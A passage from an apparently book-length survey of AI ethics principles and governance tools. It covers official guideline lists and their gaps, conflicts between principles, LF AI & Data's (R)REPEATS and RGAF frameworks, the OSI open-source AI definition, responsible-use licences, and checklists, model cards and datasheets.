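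The three official lists give more attention to the environment than most of the documents in the surveys. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics* found sustainability in 22% of the guidelines it reviewed, labour rights in 19.5% and children's rights in 6%. Most of these documents appeared before the boom in generative AI, which made questions about electricity use and jobs much more pressing.

Remedies are easy to overlook because most surveys don't list them as a separate principle. Jobin and colleagues included "remedy", "redress" and "challenge" among about twenty codes under justice and fairness, so far fewer than the 68 documents they counted there may give an injured person any way to complain. Someone refused a loan because of a faulty model will care more about an appeal than about the bank's commitment to fairness. The EU group places redress under accountability, and the OECD wants people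 to have enough information to challenge a result that harms them. Neither text creates a right enforceable in court.

### Who was at the table

Most of the documents come from rich countries. The United States accounts for 58 of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed, the United Kingdom for 24 and Germany for 20. China accounts for 11, Latin America for seven and Africa for one. Jobin and colleagues found no documents from African or South American countries, apart from those of international bodies.

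These figures exaggerate the imbalance somewhat. Both teams read only European languages, and Gornet and colleagues read only English. Corrêa and colleagues point out that 17 of the African Union's 55 members have privacy laws, which a search for "AI guidelines" wouldn't find. Countries may be discussing the same problems in other kinds of documents. Still, later authors copy the published lists, and an African regulator who relies on them will be using other people's priorities.

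Companies and governments each wrote 24% of the documents Corrêa and colleagues reviewed. Civil society organisations wrote 17%, other non-profits 16% and academic institutions 12.5%. Governments most often mention transparency (89.5% of their documents), companies reliability (87.5%) and civil society groups fairness (88.2%). Jobin and colleagues found that sectors also differed over methods for achieving transparency. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits, which give outsiders some power over a company. Technical solutions, which usually leave the company in charge, came mostly from the private sector.

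Of the official bodies, UNESCO brought together the most countries. The OECD has far fewer members, although some non-members have also adopted its principles. The EU expert group had 52 members. Thomas Metzinger, one of them, counted only four ethicists, including himself. He and a colleague were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, other members, many of them from industry, insisted on removing the phrase. The published guidelines discuss these uses as "critical concerns".

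### What happens when principles conflict

Jess Whittlestone and colleagues at the University of Cambridge argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019) that lists of principles gloss over how the principles can conflict. People who support both privacy and better public services may disagree about whether a hospital should share its records with a software company. The researchers proposed that the field focus on such tensions, because a principle guides a decision only once someone has worked out what to give up for it.

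The official lists don't rank their items. The OECD calls its principles complementary and wants readers to consider them as a whole. UNESCO acknowledges that tensions will arise and recommends assessing each situation in context, within the limits of human rights. The EU group went furthest, asking developers to weigh conflicts methodically, document the result, and abandon a design if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

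There are good reasons not to rank the principles. Privacy should probably outweigh convenience in a dating app, but many people would accept a loss of privacy in an emergency room, so a fixed order would get one of these cases wrong. A less flattering reason is that 193 governments can all sign a list that includes both security and freedom, but far fewer would sign one that put freedom first.

In a longer report for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, Whittlestone and colleagues distinguished three kinds of conflict between values. In a true dilemma, more of one value always means less of the other. A dilemma in practice exists only because of today's technology or institutions, and money or research might remove it. A false dilemma disappears once someone finds a better option. The bank that scores loan applications can face all three.

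**Privacy can conflict with checking for bias.** To find out whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group, the bank needs to know which applicants belong to that group. Many applicants would rather not say, and a leaked database of customers' ethnicity could do great damage. Jobin and colleagues mention a related conflict between calls for ever larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias and calls to give individuals more control over their data.

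The bank could guess ethnicity from surnames, but poor guesses make discrimination look smaller than it is. Suppose the bank approves 80% of applicants from one group and 60% from another group of the same size. An auditor guesses from surnames and gets one person in five wrong in each group, with no connection between the errors and the loan decisions. The approval rate will be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76% for the people the auditor places in the first group, and 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64% for those placed in the second. The measured gap is 12 percentage points instead of 20, so the model might pass a test it should fail.

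This is largely a practical dilemma, because a trusted third party could hold the ethnicity data and give the bank only the totals. The lists leave the choice open, but the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes a limited exception that lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data won't do. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

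Transparency can conflict with security. If a bank publishes the exact rules of its fraud filter, thieves will learn how to stay just below the limits. Much of this conflict is avoidable, because the principle of transparency doesn't specify what to disclose or to whom. The documents that Jobin and colleagues read call for disclosing very different things, from source code to a system's limitations. The bank can tell customers that the filter exists, what data it uses and how to appeal, and show the full rules only to its regulator.

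Some of the conflict remains. When a bank blocks a payment, the customer deserves a reason, but that reason may reveal the rule the bank used. Keeping the rules secret also stops independent researchers from examining them and finding faults that regulators miss.

**Accuracy against explainability.** A scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments is easy to explain. A model with millions of parameters may predict better, but nobody can fully trace how it reached a particular score. In *Responsible AI*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) call the trade-off between model complexity and interpretability fundamental, but they don't test it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed this in 2019, arguing that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on well-structured data, such as credit histories.

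The bank can check by running both models on the same past applications. If the scorecard gets 1,000 of 10,000 applicants wrong and the complex model gets 990 wrong, the complex one adds little. If the complex model gets only 700 wrong, the bank has to choose between 300 fewer mistakes and a clear reason for each of the 10,000 decisions. The lists include both accuracy and explainability but don't help with that choice. Rudin's argument is also much less useful for chatbots, since nobody has built a simple, readable model that can hold a conversation as well as an LLM.

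### A basis for law, or agreement on words

Supporters of the lists can point to governments' use of them. In June 2019, weeks after the OECD adopted its principles, the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. The preamble of the EU AI Act refers to the expert group's seven requirements, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems include data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Corrêa and colleagues expect their 17 principles to help legislators decide which minimum requirements to set. A shared list of subjects also makes it harder for a company to claim that it has no responsibility for one of them, such as fairness.

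The European list is also cited well outside Europe. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* examined Chinese scholars' writing on AI ethics and found that, of the 110 publications that referred to any guidelines, 40 referred to the EU expert group's and 28 to the Chinese government's. Citing a text does not necessarily mean agreeing with it, and 37 publications referred to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction.

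Sceptics think the lists agree because their wording is so vague. Gornet and colleagues quote one critic's question, "Who could be against beneficence?", and the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt has warned that shared principles can hide deep political disagreement. The surveys support the sceptics. Corrêa and colleagues classified 98% of their documents as non-binding and found practical tools for applying the principles in only 2%. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Hagendorff found only limited notes on technical application, and in just one of the guidelines he reviewed. Metzinger's story of the red lines suggests that such vagueness comes about because the easiest way to keep a group of 52 people in agreement is to remove the wording some of them can't accept.

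The evidence supports the sceptics' view of what the lists require and the supporters' view of what they are good for. Organisations that publish lists largely agree on which subjects a developer should think about, but agree much less on what to do about them. But the 2019 text did not permanently settle the question of red lines. Five years later, the AI Act banned some forms of social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. To write that ban, legislators had to specify the consequences that make scoring illegal: bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

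## How open-source communities wrote principles and defined openness

The Linux Foundation's AI branch, LF AI (later LF AI & Data), left a detailed record of how it wrote its principles, including drafts, slides and minutes. In 2019 it founded the Trusted AI Committee with two working groups. The principles group would survey existing texts and propose guidelines for any open-source AI project. The use-cases group would write code for particular industries, such as finance and cars, assess it against the guidelines and suggest changes to them. According to the minutes in LF AI & Data's *GAC Responsible AI Workstream*, most members came from large technology and telecoms companies, including IBM, AT&T, Orange, Ericsson and Tencent. In January 2020 the committee discussed "a bit of backlash" against organisations that published principles without enough practical examples.

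### From six principles to eight

An early proposal might have avoided that problem. *Proposed Approach to Workstream* (Saucedo) listed six principles for open-source projects: equitable, reproducible, governable, private, secure and accountable. Each would have evaluation criteria that described bad practice, because people find it hard to agree on best practice. One example was leaving contributors no way to return to an earlier model without serious disruption. A project could admit to some of these failings if it gave a reasonable explanation or planned a fix. After writing the principles, the group would write checklists and then look for tools to automate the checks.

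Some people worried that principles with criteria would become a barrier to entry if LF AI used them to decide which projects to host. Saucedo suggested either judging how contributors run a project rather than what its software does, or keeping the principles out of project evaluations. The final principles had no criteria and were optional for projects.

*LF AI & Data Announces Principles for Trusted AI* (Roy, 2021) describes over a year of deliberation, in which the group compared companies' own principles with texts from the OECD, the EU, the US Department of Defense and two professional bodies, the ACM for computing and the IEEE for engineering. The resulting list, like many in the surveys, was therefore not independent of the others. According to *Linux Foundation AI Principles* (LF AI & Data, 2020), the main test for including a principle was consensus across competing interests, balanced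 against the need for open and innovative technology.

In February 2021 LF AI & Data announced eight principles, which it called (R)REPEATS after their initials:

- **Reproducibility:** an independent team with the same methods, data, code and documentation can reach the same conclusions.
- **Robustness:** the system remains stable and keeps performing as its surroundings change.
- **Equitability:** the AI and the people behind it take deliberate steps to avoid harmful bias and unfairness.
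- **Privacy:** the system protects personal data throughout its life, including anything it infers about people.
- **Explainability:** people with different levels of expertise can learn how the system works and why it made a particular decision.
- **Accountability:** the AI and the people behind it explain, justify and take responsibility for its decisions.
- **Transparency:** users know when they are dealing with an AI, what it is for and how accurate it should be.
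- **Security:** developers test safety and security across the whole life cycle, within a defined area of use.

(R)REPEATS omits "governable", which was on Saucedo's list, and adds robustness, explainability and transparency. Like the official lists, it ranks no principle above another. LF AI & Data's *Introducing RREPEATS* (2021) explains that people in different regions may share principles but prioritise them differently, so the group treated them all as equal to encourage a common approach.

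### Two definitions under test

The 2020 document says that a second team must reach "the same conclusions (not necessarily the same results)". On the next slide, however, the group expects any team with the same tools and methods to get the same results. Suppose a lab reports that a new training method raises a model's score by three percentage points. A second team repeats the work from different random starting values and gets an improvement of 2.2 points. The second team has confirmed that the method helps, but it hasn't obtained the same result. If it gets an improvement of only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, it hasn't confirmed the conclusion either.

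The looser version suits AI better because training usually involves some randomness, but it works only if the lab states its conclusion precisely beforehand. If the gain drops from 3 points to 2.2, "the method helps" still holds, but "the method adds at least 2.5 points" does not. Both versions also require access to the original data and code, so outsiders cannot test a model whose developer keeps these private.

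Roy writes that following this principle "will ensure the reliability of the results", but the 2020 document states that reproducible results can still be wrong. For example, a bank that trains a loan model on biased records will get the same bias every time it repeats the training.

The definition of accountability has a stranger problem, because it assigns responsibility to the AI itself. If the bank's model wrongly refuses someone a loan, software can list the factors behind the score and a chatbot can write an apology, but neither can pay compensation, lose its job or decide to reopen the case. Dividing responsibility between the AI and its makers also gives the bank an excuse to blame the software. The useful part of the definition is "the people behind the AI", but it doesn't specify whether these are the developer, the bank's managers or the loan officer.

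By October 2021, LF AI & Data's *Trusted AI Principles* (2021) had shortened this to "humans-in-the-loop" who take responsibility for the AI's actions. That wording no longer places any requirement on the AI, but it may make the wrong person responsible. The human in the loop is often someone who reviews individual decisions, such as a loan officer with two minutes per case, who didn't choose the model and can't change it. The same slides describe a case in which Uber drivers sued the company, alleging that its algorithms had wrongly accused them of fraud and that it had closed their accounts immediately, with no right of appeal. Their case suggests a better requirement, that someone have the authority to examine such an accusation and reopen the account.

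### Two trials and a missing badge

In April 2021 the group tried the principles on two applications. Malaika, a committee member, wrote an account of the session. Researchers from the University of Waterloo and Orange presented neural networks that recognise the type of encrypted traffic passing through a network. This helps operators to plan capacity and to catch customers who disguise video as a free text service. The researchers discussed three of the eight principles. For equitability and privacy, they removed internet addresses, message contents and other details from the data. For explainability, they pointed out that the system classifies services and applications, not individuals. That is reassuring about privacy, but it doesn't explain why the system classified a particular stream as video. The researchers ended by asking for tools that offer better explanations.

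The other application, RosaeNLG, is an open-source program that turns data into text using templates. Its original author, Ludan Stoecklé of the bank BNP Paribas, showed how a bank could use it to explain to applicants why they were refused credit. Someone first has to interpret the decision, then choose what to tell the applicant and how to word it. The template guarantees a readable sentence, but the explanation will be false if the interpretation is wrong.

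Malaika's account includes no criterion that either application could have failed. Someone observed during the discussion that the principles meant different things in the two examples. The group's chair, Souad Ouali of Orange, replied that the group had deliberately worded them to apply in varied international settings.

To award a badge, the committee would have had to decide what counts as following the principles. It had planned one since 2019, but the 2020 document listed "badging or certificates" only as a long-term idea to explore, and that had not changed by June 2021. The October 2022 minutes describe the principles group's work as completed, but the committee's May 2023 agenda included the question of "whether we want to go ahead with badges". The committee's old web page, LF AI & Data's *Trusted AI*, still lists a badge among its future directions. None of these records names a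 project that earned one, so the committee probably never awarded any. Low demand may have been one reason, since only 18 people attended the first webinar on the principles.

### From (R)REPEATS to RGAF

In February 2024 the committee became the Responsible AI Workstream of the Generative AI Commons, a community initiative for open generative AI. LF AI & Data wanted the workstream to focus on concrete deliverables and also cover AI safety and legislation. The workstream spent most of 2024 writing the Responsible Generative AI Framework (RGAF) and published version 0.9 in March 2025.

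*責任ある生成AIフレームワーク（RGAF）* (Demirkan, Zaalouk and colleagues, 2025), the framework's Japanese edition, describes nine dimensions of responsible AI. It defines each one, lists difficulties and suggests possible remedies. The table matches the dimensions with the eight earlier principles.

| (R)REPEATS (2021) | RGAF (2025) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | No dimension of its own | RGAF promotes it through a separate framework for openness |
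| Robustness | Robust, reliable and safe | Safety moves here from security |
| Equitability | Ethical and fair | Adds doing good and sharing benefits justly |
| Privacy; security | Private and secure | Two principles become one |
| Explainability; transparency | Transparent and explainable | Two principles become one |
| Accountability | Accountable and rectifiable | Adds putting mistakes right |
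| None | Human-centred and aligned | New |
| None | Accessible and inclusive | New, and includes affordable access |
| None | Compliant and controllable | New, and includes the ability to correct a system or shut it down |
| None | Environmental sustainability | New |

The 2025 version of accountability is much better. It calls for a mechanism that assigns responsibility for what an AI system does, and for clarity about who answers to whom, for what, and how they will correct mistakes. Controllability also restores some of what the committee lost when it dropped "governable".

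RGAF covers whole systems as well as models. For a chatbot that looks up documents before replying, RGAF gives advice on the model, the search component and the database under all nine dimensions. This may help a team notice that a private document could leak through the search. The thoroughness also leads to repetition, such as the same advice about the chatbot's replies under "compliant and controllable" and "private and secure".

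Demirkan and colleagues leave the scoring method out of scope, but suggest that a simple one would score every component on every dimension and take an average, possibly weighted. Averaging can hide a serious failure. A system that scores 90% on eight dimensions and 10% on fairness has an unweighted average of 81%. If trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, as NIST maintains, the 10% is more informative than the average. The framework also lists the lack of measurable indicators for ethics as an unsolved problem, so it is unclear how some dimensions would be scored.

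The framework is presented as covering all the requirements in four major government frameworks, those of the EU, NIST, Singapore and China, but the comparison is too loose to establish this. Under environmental sustainability, for instance, the comparison has the same text for the EU and NIST, which says that both make it mandatory to document energy use, even though NIST's framework is voluntary.

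LF AI & Data's *Responsible Generative AI Framework (RGAF) Version 0.9* (2025) is meant to give helpful guidelines to people who build or use generative AI, and it states that "there is no plan to aim for regulations". LF AI & Data (2026) has since published a table of free tools for the framework's nine dimensions.

### What counts as open-source AI

RGAF names Meta's Llama as one of the best-known open-source models. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit organisation that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, disagrees. In October 2024 it published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The developer has to release:

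- the model's parameters
- the complete code used to train and run the system
- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass with different legal terms. The OSI describes these results as a learning exercise and doesn't certify models.

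The biggest dispute is over training data, which developers must describe but don't always have to release. The OSI argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, because programmers change ordinary software by editing its source code, while developers can often modify a trained model without the original data. The OSI also wants open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where developers cannot legally share patients' records. All Things Open adds that EU copyright exceptions allow developers to train on protected works but not to redistribute them. If open-source developers had to publish everything they trained on, they would be limited to much smaller datasets than their commercial competitors.

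The Open Source Initiative (OSI) tightened its requirement for data information before the final version. Its *Open Source AI Definition draft v 0.0.9* listed the contents of data information only as examples. Version 1.0 requires a complete description of all the data, a list of public data with its location, and a list of data that others can obtain from third parties, including for a fee.

Slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for people who manage open-source software in organisations, summarise criticism of the definition from both sides. The Free Software Foundation would call a medical application "nonfree" if its developer withheld the training data, though it accepts that using one could be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy expects it to take at least a decade to find out whether respect for users' rights requires public training data.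 Other critics consider the definition too strict. They point out that people have made thousands of new versions of Llama without its training code, and that none of the top commercial releases meets the definition.

Much of the disagreement depends on what someone wants to do with a model. A hospital adapting a tumour-detection model may need only a good description of the original data, because it can retrain the model on its own patients' scans. A researcher investigating why the model misses tumours in young women may need the original scans, because a description can show how many young women were in the data but probably not that a radiologist mislabelled 200 of their scans.

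The OSI acknowledges that training data is important for studying a model, and the freedom to study is one of the four it promises. So the critics have a strong point about research, even if the OSI is right that their rule would exclude most medical AI. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open technology for poorer countries, set a stricter rule while there was no formal definition of open-source AI. In *Core Considerations for Exploring AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, it required open training and test data and accepted that many AI products might not qualify as a result. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Open Future says the definition's main value is its clear stance on what is *not* open-source AI.

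The OSI could also have included ethics in its definition. During its public discussions, it hosted a panel from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In the OSI's *Operationalising the SAFE-D principles for Open Source AI*, the panel proposed that the definition include reflections on five goals: safety and sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability, and data quality and privacy. Projects would document who is accountable and how to raise concerns, and explain how they had considered equity and justice.

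The final definition contains none of these duties, although its data information requirement resembles the panel's request for openness about how developers gather data they can't publish. According to the OSI, the definition neither enforces responsible development nor prevents it. Leaving ethics out made the definition narrower but easier to apply, because a volunteer can check in a few minutes whether training code is public, but might argue for days about whether a project has properly considered justice.

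### Openness as a list of files and licences

Under the OSI's definition, a system is either open source or not. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) contrasts this with the three grades of the Model Openness Framework (MOF). *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) proposes classifying models by how completely and how openly developers release them. LF AI & Data, which hosts the framework, hopes it will discourage "openwashing", or calling a product open while withholding important parts.

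Demirkan and colleagues list 17 components, including training data, several kinds of code, parameters, test results and documentation. Each needs a suitable open licence. In outline, the classes are:

- **Class III (the lowest):** the model's architecture, its parameters and basic documentation
- **Class II:** also the code for training, testing and running the model
- **Class I:** also the training data and a research paper, so that other scientists can repeat the work

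A model with public code but private training data could therefore count as open source under the OSI's definition and still not qualify for the MOF's Class I. But the two approaches are related, because an early draft of the OSI's checklist, *Checklist to evaluate machine learning systems*, used the MOF as its starting point.

The Model Openness Tool evaluates a model against these criteria and generates a badge if it qualifies. So LF AI & Data eventually produced a badge, but for openness instead of trusted AI. Openness is much easier to turn into a test. Two reviewers will usually agree on whether a model meets a requirement such as "The training code is available under an OSI-approved licence", and they don't need to choose a metric or a threshold. The main value judgement is which components belong in which class.

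The list still doesn't capture all of the principle. A two-sentence description of the data can satisfy the same item as a thorough one, unless somebody reads both. Published code may not run. Even licences, which should be the simplest item, are often incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 AI releases by 15 prominent organisations on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. All were labelled with a permissive licence, which allows almost any use if people keep the required notices. Only seven (1.5%) included both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of Google's 116 releases or Meta's 133 had both.

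Most of these organisations presumably want people to use their work, so the missing files are a different problem from secrecy. But a company that builds a product on such a release can't be sure of its legal position. Software could easily catch the omission if it checks for the files themselves and not just the label.

### Can an open licence forbid harmful uses?

Some developers want to share their models but stop people from misusing them. Responsible AI licences (RAIL) let others use a model except for listed purposes, such as harassment or spreading malware. Anyone who adapts the model has to pass the restrictions on. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed such licences to make responsible use legally enforceable and to put ethical guidelines into practice.

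These licences violate the OSI's definition, which guarantees use "for any purpose". The Digital Public Goods Alliance distinguishes harms that come from how developers build a system from harms that come from how people use it. Open-source developers can correct biased training data without limiting anyone's freedom. Openness and preventing harm conflict when a well-built system could help someone do harm.

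The case for licence restrictions is that developers may understand a danger years before legislators act. The developer of a face-detection library, for example, may realise that police could use it against protesters. A licence gives the developer a legal claim against organisations that break its terms, including in countries without an AI law. Large companies employ lawyers to check licences and have reputations to protect, so some will probably comply even if nobody sues. Well-meaning users can also learn from the licence which applications the developer considers dangerous.

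Supporters of unrestricted use ask who would decide what a restriction covers. The BigScience licence, for example, forbids using its model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", which arguably rules out satire that mocks a president. Many licences also forbid illegal uses, which in a dictatorship may include criticising the government. An application built from 20 components, each with its own list of forbidden uses, would have to satisfy all 20 lists. Someone willing to commit fraud is also unlikely to worry about breaching a licence. Supporters therefore want governments to ban harmful acts rather than have software authors police their users.

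Standard wording could reduce the confusion. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found a large overlap between the restrictions in existing licences and called for standardisation. An online generator based on this idea combines ten compulsory clauses with up to 15 optional ones. People used it to create more than 300 licences in 14 months, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025).

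McDuff and colleagues also analysed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12.1% of the licensed models had behavioural restrictions, while 61.5% had a conventional open-source licence. They describe adoption of behavioural restrictions as increasing, but they also cite an earlier study that found the share had passed 20% within 18 months of mid-2022. Unless the two studies counted differently, the number of restricted licences has grown but their share has fallen.

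The restrictions may not survive once others build on a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models to the applications that use them. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the names of 9,112 popular models. They then analysed the code to confirm that each application ran the model, and scanned its licence files. In 35.5% of the links from a model to an application, the application's developer had dropped restrictive clauses by choosing permissive terms. Licences written specifically for AI, which often limit uses, survived in only 0.4% of cases.

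The researchers did not check whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose. But someone who downloads the application may never learn that the restrictions exist. Carelessness seems to explain much of the problem, since the researchers' software could find a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications.

Detecting misuse is harder still. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, consider the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Scanning code can show that an application contains a restricted model, but not whether the application's owner uses the model to write product descriptions or fake news. A small university team may have no idea who is running its model. For now, a restrictive licence is a reasonable way to discourage companies that care about legal risk, but it does little to stop people who intend harm. The evidence so far doesn't show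 how many companies it discourages.

### Openness is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthiness

Demirkan and colleagues note that an open model isn't automatically trustworthy, because trustworthiness also depends on how people develop, deploy, manage and use it. Openness lets developers look for security flaws, but an obscure model may have nobody looking, so the document's earlier claim that openness guarantees developers will discover these flaws is too strong.

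A bank could release its loan model with all 17 components and reach the top class for openness, yet the model may still be unfair if it learned from decades of discriminatory decisions. Openness helps because outsiders can prove the unfairness, but applicants would be unwise to rely on the model in the meantime. The freedom to modify a system also covers its safeguards. Someone could take a carefully tested open chatbot, remove the parts that stop it from giving dangerous advice, and share the new version. The original test results would no longer apply.

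A closed system can be trustworthy if there is other evidence for it. A hospital might buy a tumour-detection model whose developer keeps the code and parameters secret but gives an independent laboratory full access. If the laboratory tests the model on patients like the hospital's own, publishes the results and repeats the tests after every update, the hospital may have good reason to rely on the model. The hospital still has to trust the laboratory, whereas a sceptical university could test an open model itself. But more openness is not always better. Publishing the patients' scans along with the code would bring the model closer to Class I and harm the patients' privacy.

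## Checklists and standard documentation

A checklist is a fixed list of questions to answer or steps to complete. In AI ethics, organisations use checklists to remind a team of steps it already knows, to start a discussion it might otherwise skip, and to give outsiders a record of what the team did. A tick means something different in each case. If an item reminds the team to delete old data, a colleague can check whether the data is gone. A tick beside a prompt to discuss whom the product might harm shows only that somebody believes the discussion took place. A record is useful if outsiders can rely on it without knowing the people who wrote it. Many checklists mix these purposes, so it can be hard to tell what a completed one proves.

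### Reminders in a code repository

The free program deon adds an ethics checklist to a data science project. A programmer types one command, and deon writes a file called ETHICS.md into the project's folder, where colleagues will see it next to the code. The default list in DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* has 21 questions, grouped by stage of work from collecting data to running the finished model. In shortened form, four of them are:

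- Is there a plan to delete the data once nobody needs it?
- Can the team turn the model off or go back to an earlier version?
- Has the team tested whether the model is fair to different groups, for example by comparing error rates?
- Has the team considered the effects of optimising for its chosen metrics?

The questions about deleting data and turning off the model are reminders, because most engineers know how to do both but may forget. The question about metrics is a prompt, and anyone who thinks about it briefly can truthfully tick it. DrivenData says it aims to provide "concrete, actionable reminders" but also explains that most items are prompts to discuss or consider. It cannot recommend specific actions for projects it knows nothing about.

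Two of the questions on data collection have conflicting aims. One is whether the team has considered ways to limit its exposure to personal information, such as not collecting what it doesn't need. The next is whether it has considered ways to make later tests for bias possible, such as recording people's race or gender. The bank faced this conflict between privacy and fairness with its loan applicants. Its data scientists could tick both boxes without deciding whether to collect data on race or gender.

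DrivenData encourages teams to delete questions that don't apply and to write their own. Anyone proposing a new question for the default list must cite a published case in which neglecting it led to concrete harm. *Data ethics in the real world*, also from DrivenData, pairs the existing questions with such cases. This rule keeps out speculative questions, but it also means that the default list can't add a question about a new kind of harm until someone has suffered it.

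Anyone can add a deon badge, which is an image, to their project's documentation. The badge shows that the developers like the checklist, but nobody has to review their answers before they add it.

### A self-assessment that mixes facts and judgement

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI turned its seven requirements for trustworthy AI into a much longer list of questions. It tested a first version in the second half of 2019 through fifty in-depth company interviews and two public questionnaires, then published the final version as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The group recommends that developers, lawyers, managers and front-line staff complete the list together, after a separate assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights.

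According to the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, the online version produces recommendations and a chart of how well the system meets each of the seven requirements. The chart depends entirely on the organisation's own answers, and the expert group does not guarantee that a system with good results meets the requirements.

Some ALTAI questions, such as whether the system has a "stop button" and whether anyone has tested it by attacking it, have factual answers. Others, such as whether the system could have a negative impact on "society at large or democracy", call for a prediction. Many fall in between. The question about the definition of fairness combines two questions and has four follow-ups. The table applies them to the bank's loan model.

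| Part of the question | What the bank can establish as fact | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is the definition of fairness commonly used? | Whether other lenders use it | Whether it suits these loans and these customers |
| Does the team apply it in any phase of setting up the system? | Which phases, from the code and test reports | Whether those phases are enough |
| Did the team consider other definitions first? | Which ones, from the minutes of meetings | Whether it had good reasons to reject them |
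| Did it consult affected communities about the "correct definition"? | Whom it met and when | Whether they speak for most borrowers, and who decides if they disagree |
| Did it use metrics to test the definition? | The results | How large a gap between groups is acceptable |
| Did it set up mechanisms to ensure fairness? | Which procedures exist | Whether they work well enough |

An auditor with access to the bank's files could check everything in the middle column. The bank could still answer yes six times and have a model that most people would call unfair, for example if it consulted three borrowers and then chose the definition that was easiest to satisfy. A "no" is more informative, because it identifies work that nobody has done. ALTAI is therefore better at finding gaps than at showing that a system is trustworthy. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit likewise combines software tests with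 process questions that people have to answer.

### Records for an outside reader

A model card is a short standard document that states a model's purpose, test results and limits. A datasheet does the same for a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards soon afterwards. Among other things, a datasheet explains why its creators made the dataset, how they collected the data, whom the data describes and which uses to avoid. A model card's sections include model details, intended use, training data, evaluation data, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

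Suppose a hospital is considering a tumour-detection model. The datasheet might show that only 2% of the training scans came from women under 40, and the model card might give the model's accuracy for that group separately. The hospital can then decide to use the model only for older patients. The developer can provide this information without knowing who will use the model, so model cards are also useful to open-source authors, who rarely know their users.

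Most model cards are public, so researchers can check whether developers fill them in. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), the most pessimistic of the large studies, found that 60% of the 55,280 Hugging Face models it covered had no model card. In a sample of 378 cards that the researchers read, about 31% of the sections on intended use and 30% of those on training data had a heading with nothing under it. Of the sections titled "Model Details", 22% contained something else, which a simple search for the heading would miss.

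Cards have become more common since then. By August 2025, 67% of the models on Hugging Face had one, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about 1.25 million cards. But half of the cards had about 238 words or fewer, and the shortest had 11 characters. Some of the growth probably comes from software that creates a template card when a developer uploads a model. The figures also include a vast number of models that hardly anyone uses. Liang and colleagues found in *What's documented in AI?* (2024) that the most downloaded models have notably longer cards, so a typical user gets more information than the average card provides.

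Developers document some subjects much better than others. The newest figures come from *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which reviewed 100 cards for varied models on Hugging Face. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Roughly 60% mentioned uses the model was unsuitable for, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can make sense of the model's output.

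The results also depend on how strict the reader is. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked cards by hand against a list of mandatory elements and found that about 81% of models "lack all the details" in the Model Details section. This is compatible with the 90% figure for architecture, because a card can name the architecture and leave out most of the other details.

Developers probably fill in what they already know. They had to choose an architecture to build the model, but finding out where it fails takes extra work, and reporting those failures may put off users. An empty section is ambiguous, because the developer may have tested nothing or found something embarrassing. It would help if developers wrote "not tested" where that is true.

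*Model Hubs and Beyond* reports only a weak positive correlation between how complete a model card is and how well the model performs, so a complete card is weak evidence of a good model. A hospital should treat what the card says as claims to verify on its own patient data.

### What practitioners want from a checklist

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, designed a fairness checklist with its intended users, recruiting 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, including product managers, engineers and designers. They began with 14 interviews about how teams were handling fairness. Meanwhile, they drafted a checklist for six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to changes after launch, with six to fourteen items per stage.

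The researchers then held two rounds of workshops with 38 participants. Participants stuck notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or difficult for their team. In the second round, they also saw storyboards of teams using the checklist well or badly. The researchers revised the checklist after each round.

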